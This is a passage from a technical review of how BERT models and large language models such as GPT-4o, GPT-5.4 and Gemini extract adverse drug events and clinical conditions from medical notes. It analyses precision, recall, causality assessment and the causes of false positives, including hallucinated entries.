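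A more extreme case comes from Wu and colleagues' second test, on notes about children who took one of two antidepressants, citalopram or escitalopram. An ordinary BERT model had the best micro F1 in the test, 0.966, but an AUPRC of only 0.472. The researchers split each note into six chunks and classified each chunk. If they scored every chunk of the 432 test notes, at most 59 of about 2,590 contained an ADE, and a program that always answered "no ADE" would have had a higher micro F1 than BERT, at least 0.977. Yet BERT was much better than that program at picking out ADEs, since its AUPRC was far above the 0.02 or so expected from random guessing.

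AUPRC depends on how common positive cases are, because random guessing scores the share of cases that are positive. Wu and colleagues got their best AUPRC on the n2c2 summaries, 0.840, by dividing each summary into four chunks. At least 19% of those chunks must have contained an ADE, but only 5.7% of individual drug mentions had one, so the 0.840 is not comparable with the AUPRC of 0.67 for 15 words around each drug.

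### Where trained systems lose the link

Prioleau and colleagues also trained models to classify whether a drug and an ADE in the same sentence were related. BERT had a macro F1 of 0.741 when the researchers supplied the reference entities, but the score fell to 0.276 when the same kind of model had to find the entities first. Combining several models by majority vote raised it only to 0.285.

Most of the fall comes from missed ADEs. BERT's tagger found 39% of the words belonging to ADEs, so even a perfect linker could have linked only about that share of them to drugs. True performance on whole summaries is probably even lower, because the linker considered only sentences that mentioned both a drug and an ADE.

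Katz and colleagues found almost the opposite in primary care notes from Manitoba. They looked for patients aged 55 or over who had changed from one drug to another of the same class, as the patient in the lisinopril note did, and took the last note before the change. The two pharmacy students found ADEs in 355 of 1,085 notes. The researchers then trained models for several tasks and tested them on 217 notes, 71 of which had an ADE:

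| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a note contains an ADE | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Link drugs and symptoms that annotators had marked | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Find and link them, in notes known to contain an ADE | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The last row uses relaxed matching and averages five training runs. The 71 notes contained 98 ADE pairs. In a typical run, the system found about 61 of them and returned about 110 false pairs.

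For 96% of the pairs that the system missed, the tagger had found both the drug and the symptom but the linker had failed to connect them. Katz and colleagues conclude that finding entities is essentially solved on these notes and that linking is the bottleneck. Their claim about finding entities is too strong. The tagger's relaxed F1 for symptoms was only 0.64, and the 96% figure excludes false pairs, which outnumbered the missed ones. Some of the false pairs may have occurred because the tagger marked words it should not have.

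The two studies found different bottlenecks mainly because their annotation schemes assign the judgement of cause to different steps. In n2c2, as in MADE, the tagger has to label ADEs itself, while in Manitoba it labelled ordinary symptoms and the linker had to determine whether a drug had caused them. In both cases, the step that determined cause lost most of the ADEs. Changing the scheme, as Murphy and colleagues recommend, would make it easier to see where errors arise but would not improve the judgement itself.

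The Swedish system had the best result on links, with an F1 of 0.704 for ADEs when the researchers supplied the entities. An older method, a random forest, had scored 0.146 on the same collection. Kopacheva and colleagues report that the full pipeline, which finds the entities itself, scored about 0.81 overall, almost the same as the linker with the entities supplied. This is surprising, since the tagger's misses should lower the score. The score probably leaves out 20 ADE pairs whose entities the tagger missed, because the error analysis covers only 136 of the 156 pairs in the test set. The linker labelled 46 of those 136 as unrelated, so on these figures the pipeline found at most 90 of the 156 ADEs, or 58%.

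#### Flagging notes instead of pairs

Deciding whether a note contains any ADE is easier than naming the drug and the harm. The Swedish pipeline had an F1 of 0.83 for notes with an ADE, and the best Manitoba model had 0.73, but the Manitoba result is more impressive because a smaller share of its notes described an ADE. A program that flagged every note would have had an F1 of about 0.77 on the Swedish notes, about 62% of which described an ADE, and 0.49 on the Manitoba test notes, where the share was 33%.

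The best Manitoba model used GritLM, a large language model, to turn each note into a vector, which a small trained classifier then classified. The researchers first had another model, Mistral 7B, rewrite the notes under standard headings and spell out abbreviations. Rewriting raised GritLM's F1 from 0.70 to 0.73, a difference well within the margin of error for 71 positive notes. FollowIR, a version of Mistral 7B that the researchers prompted without training it on the task, had a recall of 0.76 on the original notes, as high as any trained model's, but a precision of only 0.52.

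Using GritLM to select notes before the tagger and linker ran reduced the F1 for pairs from 0.46 to 0.34. GritLM missed 26% of the notes with an adverse drug event, so the tagger and linker never processed them.

The Manitoba notes contained far more ADEs than a clinic's ordinary notes would. Katz and colleagues calculated that if only one note in 1,000 had an ADE, the same classifier would correctly flag 74 notes in 100,000 and wrongly flag about 14,300, for a precision of 0.5%.

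### What GPT-4 and GPT-4o find and get wrong

The May 2026 preprint tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, along with fine-tuned versions of them, on the 505 n2c2 discharge summaries and 2,555 outpatient notes from a New England medical centre. The researchers cut the notes into snippets and asked the models to extract drug–ADE pairs. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.524, followed by GPT-4o-mini at 0.381. The abstract does not specify whether these scores use strict or relaxed matching, a choice that could change them considerably.

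Reviewers then sorted the output of the two best models into categories such as exact match in meaning, partial match, missing ADE and wrong answer. GPT-4o had more exact matches and fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini in both settings. Both models could handle explicit descriptions and some complex ones. Notably, the models reported old allergies as new ADEs and sometimes treated the condition a drug was prescribed for as a harm the drug had caused. In the lisinopril note, these errors would produce penicillin–rash and lisinopril–hypertension, and checking the words against the note would catch neither.

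The Manitoba classifier was trained on notes labelled under the annotators' rules, but it also often flagged notes that only listed a past allergy or intolerance. It had trouble, too, when a drug's intended effect was too strong, such as when a blood-pressure medicine lowered the pressure enough to cause dizziness. Katz and colleagues excluded such cases while acknowledging that they are technically ADEs, so flagging one was an error only under their definition.

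Two other results for GPT-4 differ widely. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison, *MultiADE*, in which GPT-4 had a micro F1 of 0.25 and a fine-tuned model that classifies stretches of text had 0.52. Fine-tuned generative models averaged 0.15, but their scores varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.22) that some training runs probably failed. Kim and colleagues review 26 studies of ADEs in clinical records, including one in which GPT-4 reached 0.921 with prompts that corrected its earlier errors. That score is for recognising mentions of adverse reactions without linking them to drugs, so it does not contradict the lower scores for drug–ADE pairs.

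#### When the drug is known in advance

In *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied only patients who had received CAR-T cell therapy, in which doctors modify a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. This avoided most of the problem of linking events to drugs, because the model did not have to work out which drug was suspected.

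The researchers gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 4,762 progress notes from 293 patients, without any worked examples. One prompt asked for 25 known complications and another for any other adverse events. Two more asked about cytokine release syndrome (CRS), a dangerous immune overreaction, and ICANS, a form of nerve toxicity. A pharmacist and an oncologist independently checked the output for 50 notes. Their averaged results include:

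| What GPT-4 extracted | Accuracy | F1 | Agreement between evaluators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS grade | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| ICANS grade | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Which of the 25 complications occurred | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

CRS and ICANS are unusually easy ADEs to identify, because their names imply that the treatment caused them and doctors grade them on a standard scale. Anaemia and low platelet counts are much more ambiguous, because the cancer or earlier chemotherapy could have caused them and the note may only give a laboratory value. When the researchers left out four complications that can be read from blood counts, the evaluators' agreement on the list rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Two clinicians therefore also disagreed on some of the apparent errors in the last row.

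The scores may be somewhat too high because the evaluators judged GPT-4's answers without first listing the events themselves, which makes missed events easier to overlook. With 50 notes, a few changed judgements would also move the scores noticeably.

The counts for the whole group of patients suggest that models may treat negative statements as positive findings. Doctors often write "ICANS grade 0" to record that a patient does not have ICANS. The ICANS prompt reported the condition in 132 patients, while the general prompt reported it in 102. The researchers attribute the difference to running the prompts separately, but 55 of the 132 patients had a grade 0 entry, and some of them may never have had any other grade. Similarly, the most common "intervention" that GPT-4 extracted for the 25 complications was "no transfusions needed today".

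### Judging the cause afresh

A model can extract exactly what a doctor wrote and still produce a false ADE, because the doctor may have blamed the wrong drug. Finding a recorded suspicion only requires reading, but deciding whether the drug caused the harm, which drug-safety staff call causality assessment, requires medical judgement. The Manitoba study falls between these two tasks because its annotators marked ADEs that the clinicians had not suspected.

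An experiment in the Manitoba study shows how a model can fail at this judgement. Katz and colleagues had Mistral 7B list a patient's symptoms and rank the likely causes of each, then used FollowIR to check whether a drug was among them. For patients with swelling from amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug well known for this side effect, Mistral consistently ranked heart failure and kidney problems above the drug. The whole procedure had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.62 when FollowIR read the notes directly. A larger model might have contained more information about amlodipine. Another possible remedy is to give the model reference material, as Guoping Yang and colleagues did with Chinese notes.

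For formal assessments, many drug-safety centres use a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC). Its main categories are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", with two more for cases that lack information. From the lisinopril note alone, the link to the cough would probably be rated "possible", because the timing fits but a cold could also explain the cough, and the note does not record whether it went away after the switch. If a later note recorded that it did, "probable" would fit better. "Certain" requires that the harm returned when the patient took the drug again.

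General chatbots did badly in early tests of this kind of work. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ChatGPT and Gemini applied a WHO procedure to reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Gemini was inconsistent in 46.7% of cases and ChatGPT in 8.0%. Gemini also misidentified listed vaccine reactions in 13.3% of instances, and ChatGPT did so in 6.7%.

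#### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 on the WHO-UMC scale

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough test in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*. Three experts independently used the WHO-UMC scale to rate 337 drugs in 55 reports from FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's adverse event database. The experts agreed well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.76) after practice rounds in which they settled how to interpret the criteria.

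The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, in their March 2026 versions, and the 2025 models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tried six ways of prompting and ran each combination five times. Agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when the prompt told it to reason step by step. A variant of that prompt that also compared several lines of reasoning gave the highest accuracy, 0.804, with these results by category:

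| Experts' rating | Drugs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 0.793 |
| Probable | 87 | 0.794 |
| Possible | 39 | 0.293 |
| Unlikely | 205 | 0.898 |

Answering "unlikely" every time would have given an accuracy of 0.61, because most of the drugs were unlikely causes. The good score for "certain" is based on only five drugs. That category is also easier to recognise because the reports have a separate field for whether the harm returned when the patient took the drug again. Gemini did worst on "possible", where the drug and some other cause are both plausible. This is a serious weakness for work on clinical notes, which often lack the follow-up needed to move a case out of the "possible" category.

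#### Choosing the main suspect

Picking the drug most likely to have caused an adverse event from a list is easier than rating each drug. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, asked ChatGPT 5.0, ChatGPT 5.2 and two Gemini 3 models to name one main suspect drug in each of 50 FAERS reports. An answer was correct if it was among the drugs that experts rated highest. The models were correct in 87% to 92% of the 45 reports that the experts could assess. Four pharmacy students averaged 87%, and the suspect named in the original report was correct in 78%.

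The task was easier than these figures suggest, because the experts accepted two or more drugs in 28 of the 45 reports. The models' advantage over the original reports is also uncertain. Jung and colleagues give a p-value of 0.037, but their confidence intervals show that they counted five runs on the same report as five separate cases. The best models were right on about 41 of the 45 reports, and the original entries were right on 35. The study also does not independently support the WHO-UMC results. The same university group ran both studies, and the sampling rules and number of drugs match so closely that the 50 reports are probably the same ones.

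Both studies gave the models tidy summaries with each drug's start and end dates, the reason it was prescribed and the date of the harm. Ha and colleagues accepted only reports with exact dates for every drug. The lisinopril note has no dates, and in a real record the prescription, the first mention of the cough and the outcome of the switch might be in three different notes. A model would have to find and connect those facts before it could rate how likely the drug was to have caused the cough, and neither study tested whether models can do this.

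## Do models extract too much or too little?

In a November 2026 test, 23 of 46 models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4's high recall on MTSamples fits the reputation of generative models for favouring recall over precision, but the small models tested on German lung cancer reports did the opposite and missed most entities.

Dividing recall by precision shows which way a model errs. Both have the number of correct extractions as their numerator, so it cancels:

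recall / precision = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

The ratio is the number of extractions the model returned per reference entry. A ratio above 1 means the model had more false positives than misses, and a ratio below 1 means it had more misses. The ratio does not measure accuracy, since a model could return the right number of entries and still get most of them wrong.

### 46 models and 29 questions per note

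Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, used 180 admission notes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital. For every note, they asked each model 29 separate questions about whether the patient had a particular condition, such as diabetes, depression or heart failure. The model had to end each answer with yes or no, and another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, converted the answers to a plain yes or no.

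The task was to label whole notes, which is different from named-entity recognition. The models did not have to find every mention of diabetes or mark where the phrase began and ended, and they could infer a condition from a drug or a laboratory result. The scores are therefore not comparable with the entity scores in earlier sections, but they do show how readily each model reports a condition:

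| Model | Released | Recall | Precision | F1 | Yes answers per condition present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2024 | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 0.910 | 0.168 | 0.284 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0.756 | 0.697 | 0.725 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.609 | 0.831 | 0.703 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2024 | 0.584 | 0.809 | 0.679 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2 VL 2B | 2024 | 0.075 | 0.906 | 0.139 | 0.1 |

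Qwen 1.5 0.5B had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.151. A program that answered yes every time would have the same scores, because the annotators marked a condition as present in 1,666 of 11,020 cases (15.1%). The model's perfect recall is therefore no evidence that it can identify conditions. Llama 2 7B was only slightly better. Its published rates imply that it answered yes to about 80% of the questions about conditions the patient did not have.

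Some small models instead extracted too little. Qwen 2 VL 2B was usually right when it answered yes but found only 7.5% of the conditions. Qwen 2 0.5B found less than 1%.

Nine of the twelve models with an F1 above 0.70 had higher precision than recall, including all four commercial models (two versions each of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). GPT-4 missed about 650 conditions and wrongly reported about 200. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, only two points above GPT-4's, but it missed about 400 conditions and wrongly reported about 550.

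### Larger and newer models

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the answers. One predicted whether a language model would answer yes when the condition was present (recall), and the other predicted whether a yes was correct (precision). For the 42 open models, the predictors were family, size, release date and note length.

Precision rose with model size far more than recall did. A tenfold increase in size multiplied the odds that a "yes" answer was correct by about 3.6, and the odds of finding a condition by only 1.06. For example, a model with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.70 would improve to a precision of about 0.70 and a recall of about 0.71.

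The precision trend mostly reflects models that answer yes too often, because each yes counts as one observation. Qwen 1.5 0.5B contributed about 11,000 observations, while Qwen 2 0.5B contributed only about 75. Larger models are clearly less likely to answer yes indiscriminately, but the trend does not reliably predict how any two models compare. Llama 3 70B had much higher precision than Llama 3 8B (0.746 against 0.346), but lower recall (0.674 against 0.838).

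Newer open models tended to have higher precision and lower recall, with a higher F1 overall. They may need more explicit evidence before they answer yes, but the study did not test this explanation. From Qwen 2 72B to Qwen 2.5 72B, precision rose from 0.767 to 0.809, but recall fell from 0.685 to 0.584, which lowered F1. Llama 3.1 70B instead had higher recall than Llama 3 70B (0.785 versus 0.674) and lower precision (0.651 versus 0.746). A hospital that upgrades its model therefore cannot assume the balance of errors will stay the same, or predict which way it will shift.

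#### How far to trust the reference

A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston notes, with spot checks by a senior radiologist. No note has two independent sets of labels, so the researchers could not measure agreement between labellers.

The student found peptic ulcer disease in 4.4% of the NIH notes, and the resident found it in 23.5% of the Boston notes. The patients differed, but the resident may also have used a broader definition, perhaps counting people who only took an acid-reducing drug. If so, models with a narrower definition would appear to miss ulcers in the Boston notes.

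In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (2025), two physicians labelled the signs and symptoms in the same 100 admission notes, and scoring one against the other gave a precision of only 0.766. The language model had a precision of 0.684 and a recall of 0.697 against the first physician on 303 notes, so it returned about as many labels as the physician did. Some of its apparent errors were probably matters of opinion, since the two physicians also disagreed with each other.

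Mukherjee and colleagues used a single prompt, which did not specify whether to count the patient's past conditions. They also excluded unusable answers from scoring, which made up 31% of Llama 2 7B's answers. Counting these as errors lowers its F1 from 0.284 to 0.184 but makes little difference for most other models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trends may not extend to current ones.

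### The same models on Calgary charts

A larger Canadian study also found that size mainly improves precision. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, used records of 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital between 2017 and 2022. Despite the title, the task was closer to labelling than to marking entities, because the researchers tried to reproduce a human chart review of each patient's other illnesses. They report these averages across conditions:

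| Model | Sensitivity (recall) | Positive predictive value (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The two Llama models found almost the same share of the illnesses, but the larger one's extractions were correct much more often. Phi 4, which is between them in size, had the highest precision and the lowest recall, so size is not the only factor.

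The American study also tested both Llama models and found similar precision (0.425 and 0.746) but much lower recall (0.710 and 0.674). Llama 3 70B therefore reported too many conditions in Calgary and slightly too few in the American notes. The gap in recall could be due to the averaging method (macro in Calgary, micro in the American study) or to differences in the notes, conditions or annotators. Whether a model extracts too much or too little in one study is thus weak evidence of what it will do in another.

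### Why direct questions produce false yeses

Part of the reason is that most of the conditions were absent from any given note. The average note in the American study had 4.4 of the 29 conditions, leaving about 25 that the model could wrongly report. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to only about 6% of the questions about absent conditions, but this still produced 1.4 false conditions per note, compared with 3.3 correct ones.

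This problem is worse when the condition is rare, as in the Manitoba calculation for ADEs. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* (2025) tested whether models could find pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) that developed in hospital. In one set-up, Llama 3 found every case and correctly rejected 96.2% of the records without one. But fewer than 9% of its positive answers were right, because only about one record in 270 described a case.

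Another explanation is that a question such as "Does the patient have diabetes?" encourages the model to agree. People taking surveys also tend to agree, which is called acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this bias, including GPT-4o and two Llama models. He first asked neutral questions, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", and then rephrased them as "Is this clause valid?"

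On the English texts, all five models rejected the first option 31% to 203% more often after the change, the opposite of what acquiescence would produce. The German and Polish texts showed no consistent pattern.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whatever it means in context, but his counts fit better with a tendency to reject the statement in the question. When he asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", all five models answered "yes", meaning that the clause was invalid, more often than they had chosen "void" in the neutral version. Either interpretation is evidence against a general tendency to agree, though he tested only legal texts.

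Whether a model extracts too much or too little probably depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured answering yes and others strongly favoured answering no. Results on Italian medical records in *Are LLMs Truly Multilingual?* (2025) look similar. OpenLLaMA 3B found every case of five illnesses, but its precision was as low as 0.09. Mistral 7B had a precision of at least 0.86 on all five, but its recall was as low as 0.11.

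Newer models also err in both directions. In *MedicalBench* (2026), GPT-5 wrongly accepted 102 medical concepts and wrongly rejected 177. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 100 neurology notes and added more labels than it missed (83 versus 22), although reviewers thought 45 of the 83 were probably correct.

#### Changing the wording

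Changing the prompt can shift the balance between false alarms and missed cases, even with the same model. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (2025) used a language model to find patients who had recently lived in a care home. Recall was 0.97 and precision was 0.78 at one hospital. At a second hospital, the same prompt had a recall of 0.96 but a precision of only 0.40. A revised prompt raised precision there to 0.52. Based on the published rates, the revision cut false alarms from about 70 to about 40 but missed one more of the 48 residents.

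Rewording a prompt has less effect if the definitions stay the same. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same 17 yes-or-no items in three forms: a prose description, a prompt that asked for quotations first, and a questionnaire. The model could also answer "not documented". When Murin counted that answer as a no, the model's answers to the three forms agreed closely on 1,500 discharge summaries, with a median kappa of 0.91. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano was less consistent, at 0.81. These figures measure agreement between prompts, so all three could have produced the same wrong answer.

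Murin also had the models choose reasons for admission from a list of 47. Across 6,500 notes, GPT-5.4 nano chose an average of 1.83 reasons per note with the prose prompt and 1.49 with the questionnaire. At least on this task, asking the model separate questions did not make it report more.

### Why long lists leave things out

A model writing an open-ended list can stop after any entry, so it is more likely to leave a long list incomplete than a short one. If the chance of stopping early were 2% after each entry, the model would complete a list of 10 entries about 83% of the time and a list of 50 about 37% of the time. An open-ended list also does not require a yes-or-no answer for each possible disorder, so the model can omit one without ever having ruled it out. Both problems are separate from the output limits that cut off answers in the Japanese tests.

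The step-by-step explanation is plausible but untested in these studies, though there is better evidence for the pattern it would explain. *ATOM* (2025), a study of fact extraction from non-clinical text, joined paragraphs into increasingly long passages and measured the share of facts each model extracted. The share fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Mistral Large. For Claude Sonnet 4, it held up for simple facts but fell for more complex ones, which also required entities, relationships and dates. To keep the share of simple facts above 0.8, the researchers had to limit each passage to fewer than 400 tokens, much less than a typical discharge summary.

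Length did not have this effect on the yes-or-no questions in Mukherjee and colleagues' study. The commercial models did about equally well on short and long notes, and the open models did better on long ones, perhaps because long notes repeat important diagnoses. This contrast fits the idea that listing is the problem, but the two studies used different texts and mostly different models. None of the studies here tested the idea directly by giving one model the same notes both as a listing task and with yes-or-no questions.

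In another non-clinical test, *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) used prompts averaging about 15,000 tokens. The prompts contained 237 correct answers, and the model listed 136 of them (57%). It listed 98% of those that the search software had ranked first, 44% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and none of those ranked below fiftieth. The paper attributes the omissions to a mismatch between the request for a complete list and the way language models normally write. But lower-ranked items are usually less relevant, so the model may also have misclassified some of them as incorrect.

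Unclear instructions can have the same result. *Infherno* (2025) tested software that uses language models to turn clinical notes into structured records. On n2c2 notes, all the models had high precision, but recall varied widely and was highest for Gemini 2.5. The models often skipped drugs mentioned outside the discharge medication section, where it was unclear whether earlier mentions should count. A clearer instruction might recover these drugs but would not necessarily prevent a model from stopping early.

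#### Short lists can be too long

In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, on short documents such as emails, receipts and medical case reports. In their main comparison, each document contained no more than four correct items. When the prompt did not mention a number, 34.5% of the models' lists had more entries than the document had correct items. When the output format showed a minimum of three or five, the share rose to 55.4%, even though the software did not enforce the minimum.

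Telling the models to list only what was available removed the increase on average, but the models then missed more correct items. A hospital form that asks for "at least three adverse events" could have a similar effect when a note records only one.

Models can also over-extract by including extra text within an entry. In *EPPCMinerBen* (2026), models had to copy the relevant passages from messages between patients and clinicians. Small Llama models tended to copy large parts of the message. QwQ-32B, which reasons before it answers, had a precision of about 0.79 but a recall of about 0.55, because it often returned incomplete passages or none.

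### One model, both errors

The same model can extract too much of one entity type and too little of another. Xi, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, tested GPT-4o on the collection of rare-disease articles on which ChatGPT had returned far too many symptoms. They asked for one entity type at a time and required an exact match. With a simple prompt and no worked examples, the results were:

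| Entity type | Precision | Recall | Extractions per reference entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.914 | 0.463 | 0.5 |
| Disease | 0.230 | 0.282 | 1.2 |
| Sign | 0.426 | 0.362 | 0.8 |
| Symptom | 0.048 | 0.653 | 13.6 |

GPT-4o returned about half as many rare diseases as the annotators had marked, but almost 14 times as many symptoms. Much of this difference is probably due to the annotators' narrow definition of a symptom and to how rarely symptoms appeared in the test articles, which contained only 53 mentions of symptoms compared with 1,088 of rare diseases. The form of the request cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for every type.

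Xi and colleagues then added definitions and rules for separating similar types. The longer prompt raised recall on rare diseases from 0.463 to 0.576 and precision on symptoms from 0.048 to 0.142. But it lowered recall on signs from 0.362 to 0.221, and also lowered precision on signs.

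## Which false positives are hallucinations?

Reviewers who compared generative models' false positives with the notes found that few were invented. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* reports no clear hallucinations among 83 false positives from GPT-5.2. In *irAE-GPT*, Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 261 false positives from older GPT models and found causes other than invention for all but nine. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* reports two strict hallucinations among 134 false positives. Most of the other false positives had some basis in the record, and some were correct findings that the annotators had missed.

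A hallucinated extraction is a false positive that nothing in the note supports. An over-inclusive extraction is a false positive based on text in the note that does not meet the task's definition. Many papers call both "hallucinations", which is one reason published hallucination rates vary so much.

### Six causes in one note

Of the four ADEs the model returned for the invented lisinopril note, only losartan–dizziness is a hallucination. The note mentions losartan, but nothing in it suggests that the patient felt dizzy. Dizziness is a known side effect of losartan, so the model may have supplied it from general knowledge. This known link also makes the entry believable to a reviewer who does not check the note.

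Lisinopril–angioedema is a status error because the note mentions angioedema only to rule it out. Penicillin–rash is also a status error if the task excludes past reactions. Other status errors include reporting a harm that the doctor only suspected or that happened to a relative.

Even lisinopril–cough could count as a false positive if an annotator overlooked it, or left it out because the note never states the cause. Under strict matching, "cough" is also a boundary error if the reference has "dry cough".

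The examples for the remaining causes are hypothetical because the model did not return any. If the model had listed lisinopril–hypertension as an ADE, the relation would be wrong, since hypertension is the indication for lisinopril. GPT-4o sometimes listed indications as ADEs in this way. If the model had listed heart failure as a disorder because lisinopril also treats heart failure, it would have inferred a diagnosis from a drug.

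| Cause | Example | Is the disorder named in the note? |
|---|---|---|
| No support | losartan–dizziness | no |
| Wrong status | lisinopril–angioedema | yes |
| Wrong relation | lisinopril–hypertension as an ADE | yes |
| Wrong boundary or type | "cough" for "dry cough" | yes |
| Inference from a drug or laboratory value | heart failure, from lisinopril | no |
| Correct, but missing from the reference | lisinopril–cough | yes |

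Inference is the hardest of these to classify, because researchers disagree on whether it is an error. Mukherjee and colleagues chose their 29 conditions partly because a model might have to infer some of them from drugs or test results. In the multiple sclerosis study, reviewers counted it as an error when GPT-5.2 inferred spasticity (muscle stiffness) from a prescription for baclofen, a muscle relaxant commonly used to treat it. The inference was reasonable, but the researchers wanted only what was written in the note.

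Several of these causes appear in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, a study of discharge summaries from an Australian hospital. A clinician reread all of the best model's errors and sorted them by cause. The categories included confusing past with current drug use, attributing another person's drug use to the patient, and reading too much into laboratory findings. Another category was for mistakes in the human labels.

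### Why precision cannot separate them

Precision treats all six causes as the same error. If a model returns 100 entries with a precision of 0.80, then 20 are false positives, and the number of inventions could be anything from 0 to 20. The relationship is

invented share of all extractions = (1 − precision) × invented share of false positives

Ordinary scoring gives the first factor, but someone has to read the errors to find the second. Precision alone gives only an upper limit, 20% in this example.

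The formula also contains two "hallucination rates". If two of the 20 false positives are inventions, they make up 10% of the false positives but 2% of the extractions. A paper that reports either figure without its denominator is easy to misread.

Kim and colleagues list hallucination and low specificity (too many false alarms) as separate weaknesses of language models in drug-safety work. In one study they describe, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often reported drug interactions that were absent from the reference standard. This is evidence of false alarms, but it does not show that the models made up the interactions, because a reference standard can omit real ones.

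Even a manual review can fail to show which false positives are hallucinations. In *Relationship Extraction for Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Notes*, the reviewers had separate labels for a drug mentioned without an ADE and for something that was not a drug, but their general label, "wrong", could cover either a misread sentence or an invented harm.

### What reviewers found in the notes

Two of the studies sorted their false positives in enough detail to compare them with the six causes:

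| Cause | Multiple sclerosis notes, GPT-5.2 | Bejan and colleagues, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No support in the note | 0 | at most 9 |
| Wrong status or wrong person | 22 | 44 |
| Wrong or unstated cause | not part of the task | 186 |
| Inference from indirect evidence | 16 | no separate count |
| Correct, but missing from the reference | 45 | 22 |
| **Total** | **83** | **261** |

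Neither study required exact phrases, so boundary errors could not occur.

#### GPT-5.2 on neurology notes

In the multiple sclerosis study, the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 had to decide whether each of 17 kinds of sign or symptom was present in a note and give a supporting excerpt. The published counts imply 345 positive answers, of which 262 agreed with the reference.

Of the 22 status errors, 16 involved symptoms that the patient did not have or no longer had. For example, GPT-5.2 reported ataxia (poor coordination) when the note read "No ataxia". The other six treated a past condition, such as "Depression in past", as current. Of the 16 inferences, four were based on a drug and 12 on other weak evidence. For example, GPT-5.2 reported a psychiatric symptom because the patient was on a waiting list for a therapist.

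None of the 345 answers was invented, but the true rate could still be above zero. If GPT-5.2 invented 0.8% of its positive answers, a sample of this size would contain no inventions about 6% of the time. The task also gave the model few opportunities to invent, because the 17 categories were broad, including pain, weakness and problems with vision, and the notes were long and concerned patients with a disease that causes many of these symptoms. A model that must list every disorder in its own words has more opportunity to add one that is not in the note.

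#### Harms from cancer immunotherapy

Bejan and colleagues set a task closer to ADE extraction. They studied immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that make the immune system more active and can cause it to attack healthy organs. Their records covered 442 patients from two American hospital systems and seven clinical trials. For each harm on a list, they used a prompt to ask whether one of these drugs had caused it in the patient.

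In 186 of the 261 false positives (71%), the patient had the condition, but the note gave another cause or none. Another 44 concerned harms that were hypothetical, uncertain or only possible, or that did not belong to the patient. The paper does not describe nine of the others. If all nine were invented, they would make up 3.4% of the false positives.

On 667 notes from 20 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.797 and a precision of 0.445. If the 3.4% also applied to those notes, about 2% of its positive answers would be invented, according to the formula above. The remaining false positives, about 53% of its positive answers, would be wrong for other reasons or missing from the reference.

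GPT-4o's precision for individual harms on the same notes fits this explanation. It was 0.979 for myasthenia gravis, a rare disease that weakens the muscles, but 0.080 for fever and 0.045 for joint pain. Cancer patients can have fever or joint pain for many reasons, so a model that assumes the drug was responsible will often be wrong. The myasthenia figure is weaker evidence because so few patients had the disease that it may come from one or two people whose notes mention it repeatedly.

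#### Recurrence of lung cancer

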